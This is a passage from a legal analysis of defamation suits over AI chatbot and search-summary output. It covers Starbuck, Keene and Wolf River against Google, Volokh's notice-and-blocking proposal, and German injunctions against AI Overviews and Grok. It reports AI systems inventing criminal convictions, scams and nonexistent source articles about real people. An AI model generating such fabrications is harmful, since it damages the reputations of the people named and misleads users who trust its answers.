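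So far the courts have decided only which court should hear the case. Google moved it to federal court on 9 June 2025. In January 2026 Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent it back to the Minnesota state court because Google had missed a thirty-day deadline. Wolf River's letter of 14 March 2025 had already put the damages at $24.7 million, far above the $75,000 threshold for federal court in such cases. Large corporate defendants often prefer federal court, partly because they expect its judges to dismiss claims early more readily, so the remand probably helps Wolf River a little. No ruling on negligence appears to have followed by early December 2026.

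## Starbuck v. Google and what changes once the company is told

Mark Walters never asked OpenAI for a correction before he sued. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and film-maker in Tennessee, says he complained to Google for nearly two years while its chatbots kept generating false claims that he had committed crimes. He sued for defamation in Delaware in October 2025, and on 24 July 2026 Judge Adams of the state's Superior Court refused to dismiss the case. A complaint like his, which lawyers call notice, could supply the knowledge that Walters failed to prove, because whoever reads it learns which statement is false and whom it concerns.

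### Two years of complaints

On a motion to dismiss, a judge has to take the claimant's account as true. Starbuck's account begins in December 2023, when he found that Bard, then Google's chatbot, was linking him to a white supremacist and would produce arguments for his execution if asked. On 13 December he posted about this on X, tagged Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, among others, and asked for a retraction. Carla Sonnenberg, a Google employee, contacted him the same day, and they corresponded by email. In February 2024 Google merged Bard into its newer product, Gemini. Two weeks later Starbuck posted again and tagged Jack Krawczyk, a senior director in Google's AI divisions, who then followed him on X. Two days after that post, Sonnenberg wrote that she had tried to help but failed, and that she had resigned the day before.

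The complaint is vague about the next seventeen months. Starbuck then sent two letters, on 31 July and 12 August 2025, which reached Google's legal department. He is suing over 22 outputs that he says came afterwards:

| Dates in 2025 | Days after the second letter | Outputs | Some of the accusations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 August | 2–4 | 8 | Rape of a minor, abuse of a fictitious ex-wife, part in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021 |
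| 19–27 August | 7–15 | 9 | Conviction for violating a restraining order, the Capitol riot again (three times) |
| 9 September–17 October | 28–66 | 5 | Conviction for assault in 2001, shooting a man in the leg |

Google did not argue that any of this was true. A spokesperson said that most of the allegations related to Bard's hallucinations, which the company had addressed in 2023, according to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*. That seems inconsistent with the list, since every output on it dates from August 2025 or later.

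Actual malice concerns what the publisher thought at the time of publication, so the order of events matters. In *Sullivan*, the newspaper did not print a retraction when the city commissioner demanded one, but the Supreme Court did not consider that adequate evidence of malice. A complaint reaches a newspaper after the story is in print, and what an editor learns then proves little about what he believed when he published it. A chatbot, however, composes a new answer for each user. If someone complains about Monday's answer and the chatbot repeats the accusation on Wednesday, the second answer is arguably a fresh publication by a company that has already been told the accusation is false.

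### What a Delaware complaint has to show

Federal courts dismiss a claim unless the facts alleged make it plausible. Delaware requires only that success be "reasonably conceivable", which Judge Adams took to mean possible, even if improbable. Delaware judges also accept vague allegations if the defendant can tell what the claim is about, and a claimant may allege malice in general terms. These pleading rules are "unusually permissive", according to the description accompanying the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion of the case between two law professors.

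Google tried to hold Starbuck's complaint to a higher standard. It cited Delaware decisions that seemed to favour dismissing weak defamation suits early, and it repeatedly wrote that Starbuck had to "plead" actual malice by clear and convincing evidence. The judge found no Delaware authority that clearly sets a higher standard for defamation complaints. She also pointed out that the clear and convincing standard applies to proof, which comes after the parties have exchanged evidence.

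The ruling settles very little about AI. For this motion only, Google assumed that a chatbot's output can be defamatory, and the parties agreed that Starbuck is a public figure. The judge expressly took no position on whether claims like Starbuck's are viable.

The judge also left open whether anyone but Starbuck read the 22 outputs. If he or his lawyers typed the prompts and nobody else saw the answers, Google published nothing to a third party. Starbuck describes two people who approached him in 2025. A woman asked about assault accusations that a member of her mothers' group had found through Google's AI, and a stranger believed Starbuck had taken part in the Capitol riot. He does not name them or give the month, and his lawyer acknowledged in court that they would eventually have to give evidence. Starbuck also relies on a statement by Google's AI that 2,843,917 users had received falsehoods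 about him. The judge thought it possible that the system kept such a count and had reported it correctly.

To win, Starbuck will need to show that a particular person read a particular output on a particular date, and that someone responsible at Google already knew by then that the accusation was false. Google's own records may be the best evidence, since they may show who asked about Starbuck that summer and what they received.

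### What the letters could prove

Publishers rarely admit to lying, so courts let claimants use circumstantial evidence to prove actual malice. Besides the invented or wildly improbable stories mentioned in *St. Amant*, Judge Adams listed a motive to defame and a refusal to acknowledge or retract a known error as examples of such evidence. She then distinguished *Walters*, where the claimant had no such evidence about anyone at OpenAI. Starbuck alleges that he notified Google before any of the 22 outputs appeared and that Google did nothing.

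Neither side had given the judge the letters. She held that the claim could proceed because it was possible that the letters identified the same 22 accusations, that they reached the people responsible for policing the AI's output, and that those people could have acted but did not.

The letters came before the outputs, so they could cover the same accusations only if Google's AI had made them earlier. That may well be true of the sexual assault claims, which appear on the list repeatedly. The shooting claim appears once, on 17 October. If nobody had complained about a shooting claim before then, Google could say that it did not know of that falsehood, and it would be right under the strictest reading of *Walters*, which requires awareness of the specific output.

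A broader reading seems fairer, because notice can show that a model has a very high error rate on a very narrow type of answer. If a Google employee had checked a dozen of Gemini's criminal accusations against Starbuck and found that all of them were invented, the employee would expect a thirteenth to be invented too. A jury could reasonably call that serious doubt, even though the employee had never seen it.

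Google also argued that Starbuck should have explained how it could have fixed the problem. The judge knew of no binding case that required this in a complaint. The point will matter later, because a failure to correct is poor evidence of indifference if engineers were working on a correction and could not make it last. Timing also affects how strongly a failure to correct suggests indifference. Five of the outputs appeared two days after the second letter, when a conscientious company might still have been checking the facts. By mid-October, eleven weeks had passed since the first letter.

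The judge declined to disregard the older posts on X, although they concerned Bard and statements that Starbuck is not suing over. Google had combined Bard with Gemini, so the two might "share a defamatory design". The posts could also help to show that people close to the product knew Starbuck's name and had reason to take the later letters seriously. They look like weak evidence, though, because Sonnenberg, the employee who certainly read his first complaint, had left by then.

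She also relied on something neither party had raised in arguing about malice. Starbuck says Google's AI invented sources for its accusations, and *Podcaster and Filmmaker Robby Starbuck Sues Google* (2025), from his lawyers at Dhillon Law Group, describes links to news articles that do not exist. Courts treat a fabricated source as evidence of actual malice, but no Google employee made up these articles. The links may be more useful as part of the notice. Anyone who received a complaint listing them could have clicked on one and found no article, which would make it hard for Google to claim later that it could not tell who was right.

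### Lawyers, engineers and the bring-home requirement

The Delaware Supreme Court took the bring-home requirement partly from *Dongguk University v. Yale University*, a 2013 federal appeals case. Yale had mistakenly confirmed a forged degree and later wrongly denied to the press that it had done so. Dongguk had to show that someone responsible for the denials at Yale knew or seriously suspected that they were false. Showing that the truth was somewhere in the university's records was not enough.

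Google used the rule to argue that Starbuck had written to the wrong people. A lawyer who reads his letter may learn that the accusations are false but be unable to change Gemini's output, while an engineer who could change it may never have heard of Starbuck. Under the bring-home requirement, Starbuck cannot combine the lawyer's knowledge with the engineer's control.

Judge Adams was not persuaded that the letters were useless. No binding case required Starbuck to write directly to the responsible people. He must eventually prove that those people had actual malice, and the evidence may show whether his letters reached them. She was also "not convinced" that the legal department falls outside the responsible group, because creating and managing an AI tool "is certainly a team effort".

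Her description of that group as the people who police the output could turn out to be the most important part of the opinion. At a newspaper, the people responsible for a story are those who wrote, edited or approved it. Nobody approves a Gemini answer, so notice will never count if courts look for an approver. They will usually find someone, however, if they look for whoever could have stopped the repetition. That rule would cover a lawyer with authority to order a block. It should not cover a clerk who files the letter, unless the claimant can show that someone with authority arranged for such letters to go no further than the clerk.

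Dominion had an easier task in *US Dominion v. Fox News*, also a Delaware Superior Court case. Fox had broadcast claims that Dominion's voting machines helped to rig the 2020 presidential election. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, Fox kept promoting the claims after Dominion had emailed it information from independent sources debunking them. Dominion could name the hosts and producers who put each programme on air and ask what each of them had read. Starbuck will have to trace two letters through a very large company to find out whether anyone with control over Gemini saw them.

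A developer may also learn that its model's output is false without receiving a complaint. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley note that engineers regularly "red-team" their models, deliberately provoking bad output to fix it, and that they look for false accusations of serious misconduct, among other things. An engineer whose test report shows the model falsely accusing a real person of a crime knows as much as one who has read that person's complaint, and is more likely to have responsibility for the output.

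### Why the disclaimers did not help Google

Google relied on the view in *Walters* that warnings rule out actual malice. It asked Judge Adams to take judicial notice of its disclaimers, which would have meant accepting their contents without proof. She refused because she could not tell how the disclaimers were worded, how prominent they were, or whether they were shown to the people who asked about Starbuck. By contrast, the judge in *Walters* ruled after the parties had exchanged evidence.

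Judge Adams added that Google had cited no case on how a disclaimer affects a claim of deliberate falsehood. A disclaimer would probably not help. A seller who says a used car is sound when he knows it has no brakes has lied, even if he warned that some of his cars have faults. *Large Libel Models*, an earlier post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, also rejects the idea that a disclaimer works as a contractual waiver. The person accused in the output has not agreed to Google's terms, even if users have.

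### The chatbot's "admission"

Starbuck's most unusual evidence is a statement he says Google's AI generated, that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias designed to damage the reputation" of people Google's executives disagree with politically, including him. If the statement were true, his case would be easy, because Google's staff would have intended the falsehoods.

Google replied that Starbuck must have manipulated the prompts. Judge Adams would not assume this, since she had to draw inferences in his favour. She considered it possible that Google's AI could review and understand its own programming, that it therefore knew of a design to defame people like Starbuck, and that it had reported this accurately. She called the theory "sensational" but would not reject it before anyone had examined how the system worked.

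First Amendment scholar Eugene Volokh had already dismissed such statements as "red herrings". He wrote in *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025) that he did not think an AI's statements about the facts or the law were admissions, or even evidence of what the facts and the law are. Calvert (2026) took up the theory in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, written for the think tank AEI in September.

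Volokh's view is better. An employee's admission can count against a company because the employee witnessed or had access to what happened, and speaks for the company on matters within his job. A language model generates text about its own origins the same way it generates text about Starbuck. That process gives it no access to a conversation among executives, unless an engineer put a record of the conversation into its training data or instructions. A user who repeatedly asks whether Google designed the system to hurt him also supplies most of the answer in the question. Researchers have studied when models can report accurately on their own workings, but even an accurate report would not reveal what Google's managers intended.

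Google pointed out that Starbuck relies on its AI's output for the figure of 2.8 million users while claiming that the AI constantly generates falsehoods about him. The judge answered that a system which is often wrong may still be right sometimes. That is true and justifies letting Starbuck look for documents, but it gives a jury no reason to believe the AI's statement if he finds none. Starbuck's lawyers can question Google's engineers under oath about whether anyone gave the model instructions about conservatives, and experts can repeat the prompts to see whether the "admission" changes with the wording or the name.

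### Keene v. Google and the same falsehood a year later

James Keene's suit against Google in Illinois raises the question of notice without any theory of engineered bias. Keene went to prison for a drug offence in the 1990s, and the authorities offered to free him if he could get a confession from Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer serving a life sentence. *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), a report from Bot Mutiny, a news site that follows AI litigation, says Keene alleges that he found false statements about himself in May 2025. Google's AI Overviews, the search summaries at issue in Wolf River's suit, allegedly stated that he was serving life without parole, and later that this was for the murders of three women. One summary cited Wikipedia, which according to Keene contained no such statement. Google's system most likely gave him Hall's sentence.

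Keene says he complained on 27 and 31 May 2025, and again after 27 June. He alleges that Google apologised privately and blamed the statements on "an unknown error" by its AI platform. If he can prove the apology, it would be better evidence than Starbuck's letters, because it would show that someone at Google had read the complaint and accepted that the statements were wrong. He would still have to connect that person to the people responsible for AI Overviews.

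Google asked the federal court to dismiss the case. It argued in a January 2026 brief, reported by the litigation news service Mealey's (2026), that ordinary users would not take AI Overviews as conveying facts, given the disclaimers attached to them. In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the claim go ahead. Bot Mutiny reports that he treated Keene as a limited public figure, who must prove actual malice, and considered it disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared at all. Keene had to satisfy the federal plausibility standard, so his success at this stage is better evidence of strong allegations than Starbuck's is.

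Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October with four newer statements. He says that on 15 June 2026 an AI Overview again stated that he was serving life without parole, this time in Butner, North Carolina. That was more than a year after he first complained about the same accusation, so it supports treating notice as proof of knowledge better than any statement on Starbuck's list does. The other three statements are less clear examples. They call him a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a "former drug-dealing kingpin", and describe a ten-year sentence for a conspiracy involving marijuana and weapons. Keene denies the guns and the word "kingpin", but he did have a drug conviction. Google would not have learned that he was never a kingpin from a complaint that he is not a murderer. Google had not responded to the amended complaint by mid-October.

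### Volokh's notice-and-blocking proposal

Before either man sued, Volokh tentatively argued in *Large Libel Models?* that a company might have actual malice if it receives notice that its software is producing a particular fabrication and refuses to act. He set out the details in *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, a draft section he posted on The Volokh Conspiracy.

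Volokh's example is a man he calls R.R., about whom a chatbot invented a federal prosecution and newspaper quotations to support it. Volokh thinks a developer is very unlikely to know in advance that its model will defame R.R. But R.R. can write to the company and point out that the quotations do not appear in the newspapers cited and that there is no record of a prosecution. An employee can check both claims with a few searches. The company can then block the accusation without altering the model, by adding it to a table of things the chatbot should not output and having a separate program compare each answer with the table before the user sees it. If the company fails to do this fairly promptly and the accusation keeps appearing, Volokh would hold that it is acting with knowledge or recklessness.

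Volokh thinks a company need only take reasonable steps to avoid liability for knowing defamation, even if some false answers get through. He would require the company to prove that filtering is impracticable. He doubts that a developer whose model does well on the bar exam could convince a court that the model cannot recognise when an answer links a named person to an embezzlement conviction. He is inclined not to make the company investigate real disputes, where a chatbot accurately reports an accusation from a credible source and the subject says the source is wrong.

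Volokh supports the proposal with two analogies. He compares a developer that ignores R.R.'s letter to the newspaper in *Harte-Hanks Communications v. Connaughton* (1989), whose staff had not listened to tape recordings that might have disproved its story. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the newspaper and treated deliberate avoidance of the truth as evidence of actual malice. Volokh also points out that a bookshop can be liable once it knows that a book it stocks is libellous. He argues that a developer should be at least as liable, because it made the program that produces the libel.

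The bookshop analogy works well for the absence of a human author but less well for the remedy. A bookshop can stop selling a false statement by taking every copy of the book off the shelf. A model can produce the same false statement in different words, so its developer has to recognise versions that do not exist yet.

Even so, Volokh's claim that reasonable filtering should be enough fits the test of serious doubts quite well. Suppose that users ask about R.R. 1,000 times a month and 400 of the answers contain the invented prosecution. A filter catches 95% of the false answers and wrongly blocks 5% of the 600 true ones. Users then see 20 false answers and 570 true ones, so the share that is false drops from 40% to about 3.4% (20 ÷ 590). An employee who knew of the 40% rate would have every reason to doubt the next answer about R.R., but one who knew only of the 3.4% rate would have little.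 Users would still see 240 false answers about R.R. a year, and a private claimant could argue that the company was negligent not to use a better, inexpensive filter.

Volokh concedes in a later post on the aggregate costs of liability that allowing claims against AI companies will lead to many more claims, "sound or not". The James Madison Institute (2025), a Florida think tank, has proposed a narrower rule that would amend Section 230. A developer would count as the source of a fabricated accusation only if, among other conditions, there was concrete harm and the user had neither asked for the falsehood nor planted it in the prompt. The claimant would also have to give notice of the exact prompt and output, and the developer must have failed to fix the problem within a reasonable time, allowing for scale and technical feasibility.

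The condition about planted falsehoods is sensible and would address Google's complaint about manipulated prompts. The demand for an exact prompt is harder to defend. Starbuck learned of the accusation in the mothers' group from a stranger, who might not have known what her friend had typed. Even an exact prompt may not reproduce the answer, as Walters and the journalist found. A dated screenshot and some evidence that the accusation is false would give the company most of what it needs.

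### Filters, retrieval and retraining

The crudest correction is to stop a chatbot from outputting a name. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write "David Mayer", and OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. Users found a handful of other names with the same effect, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue over a false statement that he had been to prison for bribery, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to a sexual harassment allegation.

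A block on a person's name stops almost any paraphrase of a false statement about them, because it stops everything that names them. But a chatbot that cannot write "Brian Hood" also cannot tell a voter what the mayor has done, or answer questions about other people with the same name. A user could get round the block by asking about "the mayor of Hepburn Shire".

Volokh's table of accusations is more precise, since it would block only a name combined with a claim, but it is hard for a program to recognise the claim. A filter that looks for "Keene" near "life sentence" will miss "he will die in prison", and it may miss the name too if the user typed it and the answer says only "he". It will also block a true sentence saying that Keene befriended a man serving a life sentence. A second language model will do much better because it can compare meanings instead of words, though it will still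 miss some claims.

Shared names are even harder to filter. Bing merged information about Jeffery Battle, the educator, and Jeffrey Battle, the terrorist. A filter that blocked answers containing both "Battle" and "terrorist" would protect the educator but suppress a true statement about the terrorist. To avoid this, the filter would have to work out which Battle an answer is about, which Bing failed to do in the first place.

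When a system searches the web before answering, engineers can exclude a page that caused the confusion, add a reliable biography, or require the system to drop any accusation that the retrieved pages do not support. A check that each cited link exists would have caught the articles that Starbuck says Google's AI invented. These corrections handle paraphrase better because they apply to the evidence behind the answer rather than its wording. But they do nothing when the model answers from memory, and they fail when the evidence itself is confusing. After a well-publicised lawsuit, Starbuck's name appears beside the word "rape" on many web pages, and an inaccurate summary of those pages can turn a report of a false accusation into the accusation itself.

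Engineers can retrain the model itself on questions about the person, paired with correct answers. The retrained model may answer "Has Robby Starbuck been convicted of a crime?" correctly and still invent a conviction when someone asks for a short biography, or asks in Spanish. Repeating his name beside denials of a crime can also strengthen the model's association between him and the crime. Retraining for each complainant is expensive, and engineers have to test that it has not damaged other answers. They also have to repeat the retraining, or at least the tests, for each new model. Starbuck's complaints, for example, began with Bard and continued with Gemini.

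None of these corrections reaches a copy of a model that someone else is running. Judge Adams's opinion mentions Gemma as one of the tools connected with Gemini. The Daily Upside, a business newsletter, describes Gemma as open-source and reports that Senator Marsha Blackburn accused Gemma of inventing crimes about her too. Google can correct Gemma on its own website but not in the copies people have already downloaded, so notice about those copies would give Google knowledge of false statements it could not prevent.

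On its own search page, Google can more simply omit the AI Overview when somebody searches for James Keene and show only the ordinary list of links. Users would lose the summary but could still reach the sources. Because this remedy is so easy, a company would struggle to argue that it knew about a falsehood but could do nothing to stop it.

### False notices

If complaints can create liability, people will send complaints about statements that are true. A builder with a fraud conviction could write to every AI developer and deny it. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court gave this as a reason for reading Section 230 to protect online services even after notice. A service that could be liable for keeping an item it had been warned about, but not for removing it, would tend to remove whatever people complained about. Something similar has happened under copyright law,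 where platforms must take down material promptly after a valid notice to keep their immunity, and people have used false claims to get criticism removed. Volokh himself has documented forged court orders sent to Google to remove pages from its search results.

The actual malice test gives developers some protection against this. In *Harte-Hanks*, the Supreme Court also observed that the press need not accept a denial, however vehement, because people so often deny accusations. A letter that only says "this is false" should therefore not prove that its reader had serious doubts. A letter showing that a cited article does not exist is stronger evidence, because the reader can confirm it. A developer that checks a complaint about a reported conviction, finds a court record of it and leaves the answer unchanged does not have actual malice, even if the record later turns out to belong to another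 man of the same name.

Developers may still block a statement before checking it, because checking costs money and blocking costs almost nothing. If a developer blocks a chatbot's true statement about the builder, there is no author to object, as there is when Facebook removes a post, and a homeowner who asks about the builder will not know that anything is missing. A developer could require complainants to give evidence and sign a declaration that it is true, and could tell users when it has withheld something after a complaint. Google already shows such a notice on its search pages when it removes results for copyright reasons.

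## The Munich AI Overviews ruling and orders that need no fault

Robby Starbuck and James Keene have to prove what people at Google knew, because they are public figures suing for defamation in the United States. Two publishing companies in Munich did not have to prove this when they asked the city's regional court to stop Google's AI Overviews from repeating false accusations about them. They largely won on 28 May 2026. In the judgment, LG München I (2026), the court's three judges treated an AI Overview as Google's own statement and ordered Google to stop making it, regardless of what Google had known.

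### The scam that belonged to other companies

The first claimant is a publishing house with twelve brands and an online shop, Verlagshaus24. The second is a subsidiary that publishes books and magazines on technology and history under the name GeraMond. When someone typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche" ("scam"). On 20 January 2026, a search for both terms produced an AI Overview which answered that yes, the company was known for dubious business practices. On 26 January, the same search produced a different text, which begins "Yes, there are indications of scams and dubious practices" in an English translation of the judgment (Munich Regional Court I, 2026).

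According to the overviews, the publishers lured customers into subscriptions they did not know they were paying for, and often changed names and web addresses to be harder to identify. One overview added that the shop sent bills for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls that had never taken place. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), a law firm's note on the case, says the text also advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. Google's system had apparently mixed in information about other companies. Both overviews cited a law firm's warning about one of those companies, but the warning did not mention the publishers. Wolf River Electric complains of much the same error in Minnesota.

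A German claimant usually starts by asking the other side, in a lawyer's warning letter, to promise to stop and to pay a penalty if it breaks the promise. The publishers sent theirs on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred the publishers to an online form, which they used to complain again. On 10 February a search still produced similar accusations. Google asked for more information on 24 February and never made the promise. By the time of the judgment, the overview had changed and included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

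The court granted an interim injunction, a provisional order available without a full trial. It forbids Google to repeat eight accusations about the first publisher and seven about the second, as they appeared in the overviews. Each breach can cost Google up to €250,000, and the court can also detain its managers for up to six months. The judges refused to limit the order to Germany.

The judges rejected two of the publishers' requests. One concerned a statement that the publishers worked with a particular debt collector, which the judges did not think damaging enough to make Google prove it. For more damaging statements of fact, German law puts that burden on the speaker, whereas an American claimant normally has to prove that the statement is false. Google pointed to reviews by customers who complained that they had paid for subscriptions and not received them. The judges held that reviews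 by unknown users did not show the accusations to be true, and treated the accusations as untrue for the purposes of the case. The order therefore covers some accusations that nobody has fully investigated, such as the claim that the publishers failed to unlock digital content after customers paid for it.

### Direct and indirect responsibility

German law distinguishes between two types of "Störer", or interferer. A direct interferer infringes someone's rights by its own conduct, as a newspaper does when it prints a libel. An indirect interferer willingly contributes to someone else's infringement. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, classed ordinary search engines as indirect interferers. A search engine has to act against a linked page only once it has received specific notice of an infringement that is obvious at first glance. It becomes directly responsible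 if it adopts the page's content as its own, which a court judges from the point of view of a reasonable average user.

Google argued that it was at most an indirect interferer, because the overview automatically displays other people's information. It also argued that the warning letter had not shown an obvious infringement, since Google had no way of knowing whether the publishers had links to the dubious companies. This would have been a reasonable defence under the 2018 rule, because an outsider could not have readily told from the letter who was right.

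The judges rejected the first step of the argument. The overview answered the user's question with a "yes", sorted the material under its own headings, and gave advice, none of which a list of links does. They put most weight on the invented content, because none of the linked pages connected the publishers with the dubious companies or said that they often changed their names. The judges also held that Google is responsible for the AI's results because it introduced the AI, offers it to users, and alone can influence the algorithms.

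The invented content seems the best of these reasons, because Google cannot be passing on a third party's statement if no linked page makes the accusation. The argument from control is weaker because it would also apply to ordinary links, which are ranked by an algorithm Google designed. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the German rulings, makes a similar point about form. It notes that search engines have organised and presented information automatically for years, and that it is not obvious why an answer in sentences should count as the company's own statement.

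### Why Google lost the search-engine privilege

The Federal Court of Justice had two main reasons for treating search engines leniently. People could not navigate the internet without them, and a search engine has no contact with the people who wrote the pages it lists, so it cannot easily check whether a page is accurate. LG München I found that neither reason applied to AI Overviews. Users can navigate the internet with the links alone, without a summary above them. Google can also check an overview without contacting anyone, by comparing it with the pages it is based on.

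Google had a stronger argument based on a 2013 ruling about autocomplete. The Federal Court of Justice held that a search company is in principle responsible for the search terms it suggests, but normally has to act only once it knows of a possible infringement. Like AI Overviews, these suggestions are the output of Google's own program, so the comparison is quite close. The Munich judges replied that an overview answers a question, while autocomplete suggests one.

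They also worried about leaving the publishers without a remedy. The publishers could not sue the people who wrote the linked pages, because those people had never accused them of anything. If Google had to act only on obvious falsehoods, nobody would have to correct an invented accusation that took some work to disprove.

The judges said a court might consider a less strict rule, under which Google would have to check an overview only after a complaint. They did not have to decide this, because the publishers had complained twice and Google had still not compared the text with its sources. They rejected the further condition that the falsehood must be obvious. Grünecker thinks this rejection may matter more to search companies than whose statement the overview was. That seems plausible, since a company that must investigate every substantiated complaint needs people or software to do it.

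The European Union's Digital Services Act did not protect Google either. The Act protects companies that host other people's content, but only until they learn that it is illegal, and the judges held that Google was doing more than hosting. They also noted that the Act lets national courts order even a company that qualifies for this protection to end an infringement. Section 230 gives American platforms much broader protection when it applies.

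### Whether readers have to check

Google's lawyers argued at the hearing that users know they should not blindly trust AI-generated information and can follow the links to check it. Judge Cason had accepted a similar argument in *Walters*. The Munich judges held that a speaker remains responsible for a false statement even if the audience could have disproved it with some research. They relied on German cases about people who read only the front page of a newspaper. Under those cases, if a headline makes a complete accusation, a correction in the article inside does not spare the publisher liability. An overview is also complete in itself, and the judges found nothing in this one to suggest it might be unreliable.

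They added that Google could hardly praise the overview for saving people time and also expect them to open every link. This is a good answer to a general warning, but it does not settle what effect a specific one would have, such as the warning Riehl received from ChatGPT or a note that the sources do not support the accusation.

### Why an injunction does not require fault

The order rests on § 1004 of the German Civil Code, which began as a rule about property but which courts also apply to reputation. If a neighbour's pipe leaks into a cellar, the cellar's owner can demand that the neighbour stop the leak, even if the neighbour maintained the pipe perfectly and did not know about the leak. To recover the price of a ruined carpet, however, the owner would have to show that the neighbour was careless. An injunction concerns what happens next, so it does not depend on what the neighbour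 knew in the past.

The publishers therefore had to show that the overviews infringed their rights, that Google was responsible for them, and that Google might display them again. A first infringement normally creates a presumption of repetition, which the other side can usually rebut only by giving the promise that Google withheld. Google said that the accusations had disappeared after its system was updated through machine learning, but the judges answered that its algorithms might produce them again. This unpredictability counted against the company in Munich, whereas it hurt the claimant in *Walters*, who could not reproduce ChatGPT's answer.

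To get damages, the publishers would also have to show that Google acted intentionally or negligently. Section 823 of the Code, which also supplies the right that the injunction protects, grants compensation only on that basis. Treating the overview as Google's statement does not establish that Google was careless. The publishers could argue that Google should have compared the text with its sources before showing it. They could also point to the search on 10 February, eight days after their complaint, though a company might reasonably need longer to respond. German courts can find a company negligent for organising its work badly, so the publishers would not necessarily have to identify a careless employee. In that respect they would be better off than an American claimant who has to satisfy the bring-home requirement.

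Fault also matters if Google breaches the order. The fine is partly a punishment, so a German court may impose it only for a culpable breach. In Landgericht Stuttgart (2026), an unrelated dispute over debt-collection demands, the court expressly threatened the same maximum fine for each culpable breach. Google would have no excuse if it did nothing and the accusations came back, but it could argue that it had taken reasonable care if it installed a good filter and one unexpected paraphrase got through.

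The judges mentioned the absence of a human mind once, when discussing the statement that the publishers were known for dubious practices. They classified it as an opinion, and German law protects even harsh and unreasonable opinions. But they gave this one less protection because an algorithm had generated it and no person had come to believe it. They also found that it was based on false facts. The absence of a human belief weakened Google's claim to freedom of expression, whereas in Walters's case against OpenAI it helped the company defeat his claim.

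Such an order would be hard to get in the United States, where courts have traditionally refused to restrain alleged libels before trial. In Germany, the publishers got their order less than four months after their warning letter. But it does not compensate them for lost customers, so it would not be enough for a company like Wolf River, which claims to have lost millions.

### Hamburg, Frankfurt and Berlin

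A Hamburg court had already granted an injunction against xAI over a post by its chatbot, Grok. On 6 August 2025, Grok's X account posted a list of German organisations described as relying heavily on state funding. The list included Campact, which heise's *LG Hamburg*, a technology news report, describes as a platform for political campaigns. Campact denied receiving any public money, directly or indirectly. In LG Hamburg (2025), issued on 23 September, the judges held that it made no difference that an AI had written the post, because Grok's statements were presented as based on facts and users would take them that way. They also held that xAI had adopted the posts by presenting them on its own account.

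The Hamburg order is weaker support for the Munich ruling than it might seem. xAI filed no defence, so the judges heard no argument for treating an AI differently, and their reasons are very short. The remedy was also easier, because the false statement was a single post, still online, that xAI could delete. But xAI would also have to prevent Grok from posting it again.

In Frankfurt, a group of doctors used competition law to challenge an AI Overview that they said wrongly described a penis enlargement operation. They also complained that Google was drawing visitors away from them by putting its own text first. According to heise's *Lawsuit against Google AI*, the court thought false information from a company as dominant as Google could unlawfully obstruct other businesses, but it rejected the application in September 2025 because the error was not serious enough. PPC Land's *German court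 dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit* reports that the judges considered the overview "ultimately not false" when read as a whole. The judges left open whether the overview was Google's own statement.

Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court viewed the same feature very differently. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company objected to AI-generated lists of cheap imitations of its branded scents. The judges held that Google had not used the trademarks in its own commercial communication. In their view, an ordinary user sees the overview as a new format for search results and does not expect Google to create content of its own. They also found that Google does not determine the answer to a particular query, since that depends on what other people have published.

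SKW Schwarz reconciles the two rulings by their facts. The perfume lists largely followed the linked pages, while the accusations against the publishers went well beyond them. The legal questions also differed, because a company can be responsible for a sentence without using a trademark to advertise anything. These differences explain the results but don't resolve the disagreement about users. A user cannot tell from an overview alone whether it has added something to its sources, so if the user's impression decides whose statement it is, a faithful summary and an invented one should be treated alike.

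The courts also mean different things by control. The Munich judges meant control over the system, which Google designs and can change, while the Berlin judges meant control over the individual answer, which nobody at Google chooses. Both descriptions are accurate, but the first seems more relevant to an injunction, because only a company that can change the system can stop the answer from coming back.

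Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, a post on an Oxford law blog, sees the German courts converging on liability. "Converging" is too strong for now, because he cites Munich, Hamburg, Frankfurt and a ruling from Hamm about a business's chatbot, but not Berlin, and the Frankfurt court left the main question open.

Google said in June 2026 that it would appeal the Munich ruling, which was not yet final (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). No later step had been reported at the time of writing. Appeals in interim proceedings end at the higher regional court, so the Federal Court of Justice could rule on the publishers' dispute only if one side pursued a full lawsuit. The Hamm case may reach that court first.

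### Do such orders demand impossible accuracy?

Google cannot guarantee that a model will never repeat a given accusation. It could argue that an order without a fault requirement therefore requires something no developer can achieve, and that withdrawing the product is the only safe course. Google's lawyers told the Munich court that liability would make it impossible to use AI in search, but the judges noted that the lawyers had offered nothing to support this. Grünecker raises a more moderate objection, that treating every AI answer as the company's own statement could greatly expand its liability and encourage it to restrict too much.

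The order covers only specified accusations about two publishers, not the general accuracy of overviews. German courts usually extend such orders to restatements with the same essential content, so Google cannot comply by blocking only the exact wording. But a fine requires fault, so Google will not be fined if it takes reasonable care and an accusation still appears. It can also stop showing overviews for searches about the publishers. Heise reports that Google has already cut back overviews on some sensitive subjects, such as medicine and finance, sometimes to under 1% of searches, which suggests that it can switch them off selectively.

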